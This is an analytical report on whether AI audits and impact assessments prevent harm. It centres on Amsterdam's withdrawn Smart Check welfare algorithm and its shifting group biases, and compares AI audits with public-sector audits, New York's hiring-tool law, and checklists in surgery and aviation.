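Agreement was lower when experts had to judge quality or risk. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts reviewed 75 skills for medical AI agents and gave the same rank to only 37% of them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's mental health responses. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical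 disclaimers, where the experts held different views about what an AI system should do.

A similar pattern appears in how people read the AI Act. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements address risks specific to AI.

These are small studies of fairly artificial tasks, so the percentages may not hold in a real audit of a hiring tool. But the studies suggest a problem for frameworks, because assessors probably agree least on the judgements that matter most to applicants. An assessor can confirm that a fairness report exists much more reliably than they can judge whether the tool is fair enough to sell.

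### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, a scandal that brought down the cabinet in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money.

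The newspaper Trouw investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city handed over the model and its documents, then ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. The project went through these stages:

1. **Design.** The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace.
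2. **Review.** The city's data protection officer, its privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* also lists assessments of human rights, privacy and AI impacts. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the tool was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
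3. **First test.** The city ran the model on applications from the previous year, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. For people with a non-Western nationality, the risk was nearly double that of Westerners.
4. **Reweighting.** The city changed how much different past cases counted in training. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.
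5. **Live pilot.** In mid-2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones.
6. **Withdrawal.** In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

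The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures, and for the first model one of them pointed in the opposite direction:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Others |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Others |
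| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Others |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch citizens |

Reweighting narrowed the gap on the city's measure but widened the gap in the last row. It also made things worse for full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. This probably explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why it wrongly flagged more women.

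Some of the change could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and about 17% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in eleven such pilots. The pilot gave the city good reason to worry, but it didn't necessarily prove bias against women.

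### Did the checks fail or succeed?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, thinks the checks made a bad idea look responsible. He says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that the city used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and still went ahead. The result partly supports him, because after years of work and several approvals, the city had a model that was neither clearly fair nor useful.

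On the other reading, the checks worked as intended. The first test found a serious bias before it could affect anyone, and the pilot found new problems after a few months. The city then withdrew the system, whereas the national childcare scandal had gone on for six years.

The second reading seems right about the tests, and de Zwart seems right about the approvals. The city stopped the pilot because it had measured errors by group on real applications and an official was willing to act on the result. The written assessments and Deloitte's approval had not stopped it. The Participation Council gave the strongest warning, 20 months before the pilot ended, but it had no power to block the project.

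A company might well have decided differently. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model, and a provider with a customer waiting would have had a stronger reason to ask for more time.

It is also unclear whether welfare applicants are better off. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

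### Other public assessments, and certificates

Evidence from other governments is thinner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that since 2023, Canadian federal departments have had to publish their impact assessments and peer review findings before launching a system. The published score shows that a department answered the questions, but not whether it changed the system as a result. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, argues that such assessments work only as well as institutions' incentives and practices allow.

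For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested nine algorithms against a set of basic requirements. Three met the requirements and six didn't. The court chose the nine through a risk analysis, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of all government algorithms would fail. The audit does show that outside auditors can find problems that agencies had left in place.

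Rotterdam offers some evidence of improvement. Its local audit office strongly criticised the city's algorithms in 2021, and Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI* reports that a second audit was considerably milder. But journalists also investigated the city's welfare algorithm in 2023, so the audit office may not be solely responsible for the improvement.

The effect of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to measure. The standard came out in December 2023, so few companies can have completed a three-year certification cycle. Careful companies are also more likely to seek a certificate, so certified companies could have fewer incidents even if certification did nothing. A useful study would start following similar companies before certification and count the same harms in each. For NIST's framework, researchers would first have to decide who counts as an adopter,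 because organisations can choose which parts to use and nobody certifies the result.

### Paperwork, and what other fields have learned

Critics often say that all these checks produce documents instead of better systems. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, for example, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the system as "out of use", but it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and picks cases better than staff, which the pilot contradicted. In New York, one auditor marked tools as having "passed" even though the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown.

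Defenders of checklists can point to medicine and aviation, where checklists are routine. The best-known evidence is for the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has teams confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced the checklist. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the Ontario hospitals reported using the checklists, but some staff may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The 2009 study, which had no control group, may also have overstated the benefit.

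Aviation also shows that having a checklist isn't enough. In 1987 an airliner crashed on take-off from Detroit, killing 156 people. Investigators found that the crew hadn't run the checklist that would have caught the wrongly set flaps, and that the warning system that should have alerted them hadn't sounded. Airlines could learn from the crash because independent investigators established the cause and published it. When an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the error isn't visible in the way a crash is, and nobody investigates.

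Medical devices have a different advantage because some countries track what happens to patients. DePuy's ASR hip implant passed the checks required for sale in Europe, but the joint registry for England and Wales later showed that about one in eight needed replacing within five years. The company recalled it in 2010. Hardly any employer keeps the nearest equivalent for hiring tools, a record of whom each tool rejected and whether those people could have done the job.

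Perhaps the most useful experiment for AI audits comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Researchers randomly assigned some factories to a new system, in which a central fund paid the auditors and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. This suggests that who pays the auditor can affect the amount of harm as well as the accuracy of the report. But AI audits may be harder to recheck than chimney emissions, because a second auditor of a hiring tool might use different labels or a different fairness test.

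### Are fewer people harmed?

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination or increased it. One employer told Wright's team it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs to comply with the law. This may have spared applicants a biased tool or exposed them to recruiters who were more biased than the tool.

In 2026 the New York City Council passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. If the study covers only people who already have jobs, it will miss the applicants the tools rejected.

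Researchers could test the effect on applicants more directly by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnic origin. They have used this method for decades to study discrimination by human recruiters. To have a good chance of detecting a gap between invitation rates of 10% and 8%, they would need about 3,200 applications from each group. Comparing the gap in New York with the gap in a city that has no audit law would take several times as many applications, because researchers would have to measure both gaps precisely enough to tell them apart.
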